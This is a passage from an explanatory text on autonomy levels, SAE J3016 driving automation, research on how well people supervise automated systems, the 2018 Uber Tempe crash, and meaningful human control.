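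If the hospital instead kept visitors out of the corridors, the robot's task would become much easier, but none of the three grades would change. The difference would show only on a measure that includes the surroundings, such as the environment axis of ALFUS. A hospital that ordered "a Level 4 robot" without naming the scale and the task could receive a robot with almost any degree of autonomy.

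### The dispute over single-number scales

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended in 2012 that the department stop using levels of autonomy. It argued that the levels drew attention to the machine, when designers needed to decide which functions and responsibilities to give to the person and which to the computer. That division can change between phases of a mission, as when a porter takes over a stuck robot.

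Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues went further in *The Seven Deadly Myths of Autonomous Systems* (2013), which lists as a myth the belief that autonomy has a single dimension. They distinguished self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, which is freedom from outside control. The delivery robot is largely self-sufficient but has little self-directedness, since it can find its own way but goes only where staff send it. A toy robot that wanders freely but gets stuck on rugs has the opposite combination. Ranking the two robots on a single scale requires deciding which property matters more.

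Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argued in 2020 that more automation need not mean less human control. He treated the two as separate dimensions and argued that a well-designed system can have a high degree of both. A digital camera sets focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer chooses the subject and the moment and can override the settings. A hospital robot could steer itself while staff see its route in advance, close a corridor to it by touching a map, and stop it remotely from any ward. A cart that a person drives over a poor video link has little automation and gives the driver little control.

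This seems right about a machine as a whole, but less so about a single decision. When the robot reaches the visitors, it either waits for the nurse or doesn't, however good its map is. Sheridan and Verplank's levels still describe those options well, but the level of one decision does not measure how much control people have over the robot.

Defenders of levels also cite experiments. Mica Endsley and David Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved. Earlier designers had usually given each task entirely to the person or to the machine. While the automation worked, people performed best when the computer carried out the actions, but people who had this help recovered less well when the automation failed. The result gives designers a reason to care about levels, but it also supports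 the critics, because the effect depended on which function the computer took over as well as how much it did.

In 2018 Endsley defended levels of automation as a central design choice with measurable effects on the people who work with a machine. Kaber questioned the assumptions behind such frameworks and argued that they have limited predictive power. On that view, levels can help designers set out their options but are a weak guide to how people will behave.

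In *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, the naval engineers Frizell and Weir (2024) limit autonomy scales to grading each relationship between an operator and an automated function. They reject a single grade for a large warship because its subsystems can be at different levels at once. In their example, a team leader supervises several operators who each control one task. The designers automate two of those tasks and assign one person to monitor both. The ship now needs fewer people, but that person has to watch machines that are in control and take over at short notice, which Frizell and Weir consider a relationship to avoid. They warn that designers may create it without noticing, especially if they believe they have automated a complete task when they have automated only part of one.

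## The six levels of driving automation

The car industry's usual scale of driving automation runs from Level 0 to Level 5. It comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers know by its number, J3016. The scale distinguishes cars that monitor the road themselves from cars whose makers still rely on the driver to notice hazards, such as a mattress lying in the road. A car of the second kind can seem to have taken over the driving if it keeps its lane and its distance. SAE International, an engineers' association, first issued J3016 in January 2014. It took most of the levels from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and added a sixth, Level 5, for systems that can drive anywhere.

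SAE and ISO revised the text together in April 2021, and standards catalogues still list that edition as current. They began work in August 2023 on a successor, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*.

### The terms behind the levels

The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving. SAE divides it into six parts: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres such as overtaking, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. The task excludes deciding where and when to travel, so a navigation program that picks the whole route does none of it.

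Only a system that performs part of this task on a sustained basis gets a level above 0. Automatic emergency braking intervenes for a moment and leaves the driver's job as it was, so it stays at Level 0. Ordinary cruise control stays there too, because it holds a speed without responding to other traffic. Adaptive cruise control keeps a gap to the car in front and reaches Level 1. (Antsaklis's definition was more generous to ordinary cruise control.)

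The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as types of road, speeds, weather and time of day. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle designed to run only on a military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour. All the conditions have to hold at once, so after dark this vehicle is outside its domain even on the base.

Fallback is the response when the system fails or is about to leave its domain. Either a person carries on driving, or a person or the system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't continue. The stop can be riskier than the name implies, because it may be in a lay-by, but SAE also accepts a stop in the vehicle's current path, which is hardly safe on a busy motorway.

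SAE treats fallback as a separate ability from driving. A system may drive well in a traffic jam and still be unable to get the vehicle off the road when a radar sensor fails.

### Four questions

With these terms, a feature's level follows from a short series of questions:

1. Does the system steer or control speed on a sustained basis? If it does neither, it is at Level 0, and if it does only one of them, at Level 1.
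2. If it does both, does it also do all the watching and responding that the road requires? If not, it is at Level 2.
3. If it performs the whole driving task, does it ever need a person for the fallback? If so, it is at Level 3.
4. If it never does, is its domain limited? A limited domain makes it Level 4 and an unlimited one Level 5.

| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Domain |
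|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | One each for driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Fallback user | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
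| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The person's job changes most between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 system detects some things, such as the car ahead, but the driver has to handle whatever it misses. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, gives the rule of thumb that anyone the maker expects to pay attention is still driving.

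A Level 2 driver is on the loop, because the car acts unless she corrects it. Her position is worse than that of the nurse who had eight seconds' notice from the hospital robot, because she may get no notice. At Level 3, she is out of the loop for each manoeuvre until the system prompts her to take over.

A Level 5 car can drive itself wherever a typically skilled person reasonably could. It may still pull over in a blizzard that would stop a human driver. According to *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a guide to the scale from the Russian newspaper Kommersant, no system had reached Level 5 by early 2026.

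### Three features, step by step

General Motors' Super Cruise lets a driver take her hands off the wheel on the motorway. It steers and controls speed, so it is at least Level 2. Whether it is higher depends on who watches the road, not on whether her hands are on the wheel. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for J3016, told Brooke and Visnic, two editors at SAE, that Super Cruise does not guarantee a warning when something goes wrong. The driver has to be ready if, for example, a load falls off the lorry in front, and a camera checks her face to make sure she is paying attention. Super Cruise is therefore a Level 2 system.

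A traffic-jam feature for motorways also steers and controls speed, but within its domain of dense, slow traffic it does all the monitoring and responding as well, so the driver can read. If the traffic clears, or if the car reaches a crash where police are sending vehicles off at the next exit, the feature alerts her to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while she does. It is at Level 3 because it depends on her for the fallback.

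It would stay at Level 3 even if it could sometimes park itself on an empty hard shoulder because, as Wendling pointed out, the failure might happen on a bridge with no shoulder. Some cars will stop in their lane and switch on the hazard lights if the driver ignores the request, but SAE calls this a failure mitigation strategy, not fallback, because the driving system has disengaged by then.

SAE gives the example of a robotaxi that operates within a mapped city centre and suffers a system failure. It switches on its hazard lights, moves to the side of the road, parks and calls for help. The passengers do none of this, so the vehicle passes the third question, but it is Level 4 because it cannot leave the city centre.

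### A level belongs to a feature in use

SAE assigns a level to the feature engaged at a given moment rather than to the car, because one car can have features at several levels. A commuter might drive to the motorway herself at Level 0, switch on adaptive cruise control at Level 1, let a Level 3 feature handle a traffic jam, and leave the car outside a car park for a Level 4 feature to park. An account of a crash therefore has to establish which feature was engaged at the time.

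SAE also avoids the words "autonomous" and "self-driving". People use both loosely, sometimes even for systems that do only part of the driving.

A feature's level reflects what the manufacturer designed it to do. SAE accepts that no set of tests could determine the level conclusively. A hundred successful emergency stops would not show whether the manufacturer expects the driver to be ready to intervene in the next one. The manufacturer therefore assigns the level, based on its knowledge of the feature's design and testing.

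A driver who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is running is still its fallback user. A Level 5 system stays at Level 5 even if it encounters one road it can't handle. A prototype robotaxi stays at Level 4 while a test driver sits behind the wheel, ready to correct it. These classifications are odd, but they make sense if the level describes who is supposed to do what. It follows that the level is a poor guide to how well the person or machine is doing the job.

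### Help from a distance

Robotaxi companies employ people who help vehicles from an operations centre, and the 2021 edition introduced definitions for this work. In remote driving, a person performs some or all of the driving task in real time, such as steering or braking. In remote assistance, the person gives information or advice to a vehicle that cannot determine how to continue, and the vehicle does the driving.

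Wendling gives the example of a robotaxi that can pass a double-parked car only by crossing a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. The robotaxi stops and signals the operations centre. An operator who steers it around the car with a joystick, watching through its cameras, is driving remotely. If she instead sends an instruction and the robotaxi makes the manoeuvre itself, she is providing remote assistance, and the robotaxi remains at Level 4.

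Remote assistance does not change a vehicle's automation level, because the level depends on who performs the driving task and who handles the fallback, and the assistant does neither. The vehicle still has to judge the gap in the oncoming traffic. If the assistant is slow to answer, the vehicle waits, and the main consequence is a queue behind it. Delay is more dangerous when a person drives the vehicle remotely. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 14 metres in a second, so a one-second delay in the video link could be enough for it to hit someone.

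The standard is slightly more lenient than Wendling, who said that remote driving would make the robotaxi Level 3. In one of its examples, a delivery vehicle on a closed campus breaks down and parks itself by the roadside, and it is still Level 4 even though a remote driver then brings it home. A vehicle's level drops if it relies on a remote person for the fallback. On that reading, a robotaxi that can always stop safely by itself might stay at Level 4 even if a remote driver occasionally drove it round an obstacle.

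An assistant can still cause an accident. In another of SAE's examples, a vehicle stops for a large object, and the assistant looks through its cameras, decides that the object is an empty bag, and tells the vehicle to drive over it. She is in the loop for that decision, and if the bag is full of bricks, her mistake matters more than anything the vehicle does next. The level also does not indicate how often vehicles need such help. A fleet whose vehicles call once a month and a fleet whose vehicles call at every junction could both be Level 4.

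Industry guidance has started to cover this work. In August 2026, AVSC (2026), a safety consortium run by an SAE affiliate, published a voluntary best practice for companies on the training, assessment and well-being of remote assistants and the design of their screens.

### Criticism of the levels

SAE calls the levels nominal, meaning that the numbers are names, and rejects the common reading of them as a ranking in which each level is better or safer than the one below. Its best evidence is that driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature that copes with open roads and bad weather is much harder to build. *Simplified Proposal for Vehicle Automation Modes*, from the public education campaign PAVE, also warns that a higher level is not necessarily safer.

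That reply works for safety and sophistication, but less well for order. Each further question moves more of the driving from person to system, and SAE describes "a step-wise progression through the levels", so readers have some reason to see a ladder. An essay in Technology and Society raises a different objection, that the levels make a poor roadmap because they point towards full automation without addressing whether it is desirable. A town might reasonably prefer slow Level 4 shuttles on three fixed routes to Level 5 cars everywhere.

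SAE answers more broadly that J3016 is a vocabulary that imposes no requirements, and that failing to meet the definition of Level 4 does not make a feature unsafe. Wendling called it a convention that "could be other than it is", and remarked that its critics could not have these arguments without its terms. She also described it as an engineering standard that was not really aimed at the public. That description is harder to accept, because SAE's guiding principles call for the text to be useful in law, the media and public discourse, and one of its stated purposes is to help lawmakers decide what their rules cover.

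A more serious complaint is that the maker assigns the level, so it can call a very capable system Level 2 and leave the driver responsible for whatever goes wrong. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports that Chinese carmakers often defended themselves after accidents by arguing that the feature was merely an assistant and the driver had not paid attention, while their marketing promised "L2.9 smart driving". In October 2025 a Changan car in driving-assistance mode ran into a broken-down lorry on an expressway in Jiangxi Province and killed a family of three. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. Investigators named over-reliance on the system and distraction as the main causes.

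The Level 2 label is defensible because a system that handles 999 hazards in a thousand still needs someone to watch for the last one, and calling it Level 3 would imply that the driver could stop watching. The standard also rules out one form of understatement, since a feature designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 when a test driver supervises it. But outsiders can't easily check which level a company intended. Wendling expects legal liability and competitors to restrain makers that claim too high a level. Neither puts much pressure on makers that claim too low a level, and these makers have a strong incentive to keep the driver formally in charge. SAE calls its levels technical, not legal, so whether the label should determine who pays is a question for the law.

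Level 3 attracts a different objection, because the person in the driver's seat isn't driving but must stay ready to. She is allowed to read, but not to sleep or climb into the back seat, and she might have to drive within seconds. SAE compares her to someone who notices a fire alarm without having listened for it. Wendling added that a car cannot sensibly hand over control in an emergency, so it has to deal with every time-critical danger itself before it asks her to take over. Germany had already written this principle into law.

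These replies answer only part of the objection. SAE also expects her to notice some failures that the car does not warn her about, such as a burst tyre that pulls it to one side, and then to judge whether to keep driving or stop. People who hear a fire alarm have to do one simple thing, whereas she has to put down her book and work out where the surrounding traffic is. Experiments have to measure how long people need for that.

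### Alternatives that start from the person

Philip Koopman, who works on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the levels may suit engineers but not drivers. His *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* (2021) proposes four modes instead: assistive, supervised, automated and autonomous. They sort vehicles by who is responsible for the driving, for driving safety and for other safety matters. Other safety matters might include checking that children are wearing seat belts, which nobody does by default in a car without a driver. PAVE's *A User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* presents the modes as an addition to the levels for public discussion, so engineers could use both.

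In *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation*, Koopman (2021) argues that any scheme for consumers has to be clear from a single picture. Wendling more or less conceded that J3016 fails this test. Her committee tried to draw the levels for the public but found no correct way to show monitoring of the road, which is what separates Level 2 from Level 3.

The autoevolution article *AV Safety Expert Proposes a New Classification for Autonomy Levels* describes another version of Koopman's scheme, in which vehicle testing has its own category. This would help classify prototype robotaxis, because "Level 4" describes what their makers hope to build, while the important fact for a cyclist beside one is that a test driver may have to catch its mistakes.

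Simpler schemes define the levels by which parts of the body the driver must use. Kommersant's guide gives the popular shorthand: "hands on" for Level 1, "hands off" for Level 2, "eyes off" for Level 3 and "mind off" for Level 4. This is easy to remember but wrong for many cars. According to Wendling, most Level 2 systems in 2021 monitored the driver through sensors in the steering wheel, so the driver was supposed to keep hold of it. *Defining a New Taxonomy for Consumer Autonomous Vehicles*, by the driving-system supplier Mobileye, avoids this mistake by separating "eyes-on/hands-on" from "eyes-on/hands-off", both of which can be Level 2.

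Marketers use "Level 2+" for systems that seem better than Level 2 but still need watching. Wendling insisted that there are no levels in between, because the driver either has to pay attention or doesn't. Koopman replied on his blog, Safe Autonomy, that people use the term whether SAE approves or not, so SAE had better define it. He worries that drivers stop paying attention once they no longer have to steer, and he suggests combining cameras that monitor the driver with software that keeps a feature from running outside its domain. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, he argues that safety depends on whether the supervising driver can intervene effectively when needed, which he considers harder than it sounds.

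## How well people supervise automated systems

On-the-loop control depends on the person watching to notice a problem and act in time. The nurse who had eight seconds to stop a hospital robot needed 1.5 seconds to notice the alert, assuming she was paying attention. Research on plant operators, pilots and drivers suggests that people supervising automated systems often are not.

The classic account of why automated systems are difficult to supervise is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which mainly discusses process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge observed that designers often automate a task because they consider the human operator unreliable, but leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator usually still has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Watching requires steady attention to catch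 failures that rarely happen, and taking over requires skills the operator no longer practises.

### Attention, trust and skill

Bainbridge based her point about attention on experiments by Norman Mackworth, who had studied why wartime radar operators missed signals. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed more of these as the session went on. Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Drivers on a motorway have more to look at than a blank dial, so half an hour is not a precise limit for them.

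An alarm can monitor the system instead of a person, but someone then has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants had operators log readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Attention also depends on what the supervisor expects. Automation complacency is inadequate checking of a system, typically by someone who has rarely seen it fail. The US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) cites evidence of it from air traffic control, aviation crashes, simulated industrial plants and the grounding of a passenger ship. People detect failures less well when failures are rare, so supervision can get worse as a system becomes more reliable.

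Suppose a driver assistance system makes ten dangerous errors per million kilometres and drivers catch nine of them. An improved version makes five, but drivers have come to trust it and catch only four. One error per million kilometres still goes uncaught, so the improvement has prevented no crashes.

Operators who mainly monitor a system also lose skill at controlling it. Bainbridge notes that experienced plant operators move a process to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct, so that the process swings around the target. After years of monitoring, an expert may control the plant like a beginner when she has to take over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Frizell and Weir describe a related dilemma on warships, where the longer a machine works alone, the more labour it saves but the less practice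 its operator gets.

A supervisor also needs to know what is going on. Frizell and Weir use the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, which consists of perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A driver who looks up from a book may see the brake lights ahead at once, but she needs longer to work out that the lorry beside her is about to pull out. Bainbridge noted that plant operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this kind of awareness.

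Automation can make it harder for a supervisor to understand the situation by hiding a fault. If a tyre slowly loses air, a lane-centring system may steer against the resulting pull, and the driver may feel nothing until the system can no longer compensate. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers need to resume control, with 4,556 participants in total. Almost all used driving simulators, and only five used a real car. Takeover time ran from the alert, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies' 520 average times, a few of them estimated from medians, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

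These times mean more as distances:

| Time | Where the figure comes from | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.72 seconds | Mean across the 129 studies | 38 metres | 98 metres |
| 7 seconds | An earlier review's minimum for a fully distracted driver | 97 metres | 253 metres |
| 10 seconds | Another review's adequate warning time | 139 metres | 361 metres |

At 130 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 36 metres a second, so it would have to recognise a stationary obstacle from about 360 metres away to give ten seconds' warning. The radar on the test car Uber used in 2018 reached 180 metres. Newer sensors reach further, but it is still much easier to give a long warning of the end of a mapped road than of a mattress in the lane.

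How quickly drivers take over depends a good deal on what they were doing beforehand. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds on average, during which a car at motorway speed travels 48 metres. Drivers who had their eyes closed took 1.19 seconds longer than alert drivers with nothing else to do. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

Drivers who responded slowly could sometimes have responded faster. The longest average response time, almost 20 seconds, came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. Responses averaged 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency.

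A safe design also has to allow for people who are slower than average. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, stressed that the meta-analysis used averages, that individual drivers could have taken much longer, and that collisions come from these outliers. They also pointed out that the meta-analysis measured how soon drivers took over, not how well they drove afterwards. A short takeover time can therefore include dangerous driving, such as taking the wheel after two seconds and swerving into the next lane.

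Simulator results may not carry over to the road. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and compared their meta-analysis with 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The manufacturers' average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, with an overall average of 1.14 seconds. That is less than half the simulator mean, but the people in these cars were presumably test drivers with a duty to watch the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly a commuter watching a film would take over.

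Liang and colleagues propose judging a system by its takeover buffer, the warning time minus the time the driver needs. If a car gives seven seconds' warning and the driver needs three, the buffer is four seconds. A negative buffer means time runs out before the driver is ready. But a driver who gets a very long warning and sees nothing wrong may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. The reviewers favour warnings that adapt to the driver and the situation, although they offer the underlying relationship only as a hypothesis that needs testing.

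### Partial automation in everyday driving

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by US insurers, has studied how people use Level 2 systems and whether cars with these systems crash less often.

In a four-week field trial that IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 2021, a small group of volunteers drove cars with such features. After a month with Volvo's lane-centring system, they had become used to it and were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, though they might have used that time to learn its limits.

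Crashes should fall if attentive drivers and the automation back each other up. In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) examined crash rates of Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017 to see whether partial automation reduced crashes more than simpler safety systems, such as automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention, already did. BMW's system did not significantly reduce crashes beyond what lane departure prevention achieved alone.

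Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist crashed less on motorways, but also on roads with limits of 35 miles per hour or lower, where drivers would seldom have switched the system on. The difference may therefore have come from the owners or from other equipment in the cars.

Insurance claims support the same conclusion. CleanTechnica (2024) reports that Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8 percent fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, and that ProPILOT Assist added no further benefit. In a statement accompanying the new research, the president of IIHS (2024) compared partial automation to power windows and heated seats.

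None of this shows that partial automation causes crashes, and the cars in these studies are now fairly old. Still, automatic braking, which backs up a human driver, appears to prevent damage, and there is no comparable evidence that partial automation, which the driver must supervise, does the same.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo that drove itself along a mapped route. The operator in the driver's seat was on the loop, meaning she had to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

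The car approached at about 70 kilometres per hour. According to NTSB, its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until it happened. The software never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
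| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore treated her as a new object and could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had also not provided for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. In terms of the four stages of a task, the car acquired the information early enough but failed to analyse it correctly.

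The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. In that second, the software could check the hazard and the operator could take control, but she was not alerted that the delay had begun. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, braking within Uber's limits could no longer prevent the collision, and the system was designed not to brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash. The car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

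The operator's phone was streaming a television show near the bottom of the centre console. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards that spot. On an earlier pass along the same road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Before the crash she looked down for about five seconds, then looked up one second before the impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked after it.

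She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet that displayed information about the car, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. In experiments with urgent takeovers, the average takeover time was 2.25 seconds, which is within that range, so an attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash, but with little time to spare.

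Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever it was driving. Both companies considered Volvo's and Uber's systems incompatible, because their radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's movement. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 16 kilometres per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a track test by the British firm Thatcham Research, the standard car also avoided a dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

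The second safeguard was another operator. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one operator with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. This removed a second observer and made it easier for the remaining operator to watch television.

Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. In the year before the crash, it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked recordings of the operator in the crash, who had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

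The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency; insufficient oversight by Arizona; and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. They charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

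### One person, many machines

The operator in Tempe had only one car to watch. Companies that run fleets want each person to handle several, and the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich gave a simple formula for the limit in 2003. Let *N* be the time a robot can work before it needs attention, and *I* the time each intervention takes. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can control, is then

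*F* = *N* / *I* + 1.

If a hospital robot can work alone for 120 seconds and each intervention by a nurse takes 20 seconds, then *F* = 120 / 20 + 1 = 7. While the first robot works alone, the nurse can help six others and return to the first just as it needs help again.

That result depends on perfect timing and leaves her no rest. If the two times vary at random around the same averages, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 32 seconds before she can start helping a robot. With five robots, the wait falls to about 16 seconds. The formula also leaves out the time she needs to understand each new situation. If that adds ten seconds to every intervention, fan-out drops from seven to five.

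Robotaxi fleets now operate with far higher ratios of vehicles to people. In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. For a fan-out of 43, each vehicle has to work alone for 42 times as long as an intervention takes. If a call lasted 30 seconds, each vehicle could call about once every 21 minutes. The actual requirement is looser because some of the fleet is parked at any moment. Tesla opened its Austin service much more cautiously in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat of each car.

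Waymo's assistants answer requests from vehicles, which keep driving or wait in the meantime. The assistants don't have to watch 43 vehicles for mistakes, which nobody could do. This avoids most of the vigilance problem, but it only helps when a vehicle detects its own difficulty. The Uber car recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late for a remote assistant to do anything useful. High fan-out is therefore evidence that vehicles seldom request help, but it is weak evidence about the mistakes they make without requesting it.

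### What improves supervision

Design can make supervisors faster and more attentive. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues combined, alerts with sound or vibration cut takeover time by 1.41 seconds compared with visual alerts alone, though that estimate comes from five or fewer studies. At motorway speed, a car travels 51 metres in that time. Drivers who had already taken over once in an experiment were also a second faster the next time, but these results can't show whether the benefit of practice lasts for months.

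The way a car responds to steering may also affect how well drivers supervise it. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 owners of vehicles with partial automation. Some systems stay on when the driver adjusts the steering, and others switch off. Owners of systems that stay on were 40 to 48 percent less likely to say they would leave the steering entirely to the car in situations that would make most people uneasy. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggested that people may hesitate to intervene if they have to reactivate the system every time. The survey recorded only what owners said they would do, and drivers who like to steer may choose different cars.

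Driver monitoring deals with inattention directly, and some laws now require it. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed cameras that alerted operators when they looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. It also restored the second operator, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. The NTSB welcomed these changes, but Uber had also limited testing to a one-mile loop at up to 40 kilometres per hour, so nobody could tell from its later record how much the cameras contributed. Cameras measure where a driver is looking, which is easier to check than whether she understands what she sees.

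Bainbridge thought the choice between an automatic response and a manual takeover depended mainly on how fast a failure develops. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. A hospital robot, for example, can usually just stop. Manual takeover is realistic if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what has happened. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. She thought engineers should not build the plant if they could not provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

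Supervision also works better when the supervisor has something to do. Frizell and Weir accept a human monitor for short, distinct tasks such as parking, where the driver can stay engaged throughout. Bainbridge observed that operators in plants with frequent alarms get plenty of practice during normal work. For other plants, she recommended a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator training if that was impractical. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she advised teaching general strategies for extreme situations rather than specific responses. She expected the most reliable systems to need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice at work.

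## Meaningful human control and responsibility for harm

A person can be in or on the loop and still have little control over what a machine does, because they may be distracted, badly informed or too slow. Meaningful human control is a stricter standard, which requires that a system's behavior respond to human reasons and that someone who understands the system can be held responsible for what it does. The standard comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, but philosophers and engineers now apply it to cars and robots too.

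### Where the phrase came from

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It wanted people, not computers, to remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and morally responsible for them. Late that year, governments agreed to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that limits arms such as landmines and blinding lasers.

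*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes critics' three main objections to autonomous weapons: machines could not reliably tell civilians from combatants, no machine should decide whether a person dies, and there might be nobody to hold responsible for an unlawful killing. The demand for meaningful human control covered all three objections and avoided the question of which control loop a person was in.

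Governments and scholars could support "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it required, so an engineer could not tell from the phrase alone which kind of control to design for. Some, such as Peter Asaro, held that a human operator has to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda argued that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures when they choose a weapon and decide where to send it, even if nobody approves the final strike.

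### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven looked for a definition of meaningful human control in the philosophy of free will. According to John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a good reason to go out and help a person in the street, yet be unable to go. His decisions do not respond well enough to reasons, so he is not to blame for staying indoors. A brainwashed person may respond well to reasons but is not responsible, because the process behind the decision is not their own.

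Their account treats a machine as part of the process by which people act. When a hospital sends a robot to the laboratory, the robot's software is one link between the hospital's reasons and what happens in the corridor. Such a system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Whether it does depends on how it would behave if the circumstances were different. A thermometer tracks temperature because its mercury would stand lower if the room were colder. Similarly, a robot tracks patients' safety only if it would behave differently whenever their safety required it.

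Good results can hide a failure of tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It seemed very accurate, but most of the wolves had snow behind them, and the program relied on the snow, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A hospital robot could go wrong in the same way if everyone who played a frail patient in its tests wore a pale gown. It might then keep well clear of people in gowns but pass too close to a patient on crutches who had put on her coat to go home.

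The robot has to track reasons as well as facts. If it recognises that the patient is unsteady but passes close to her anyway, it has the facts right but is not responding to the reason for keeping away.

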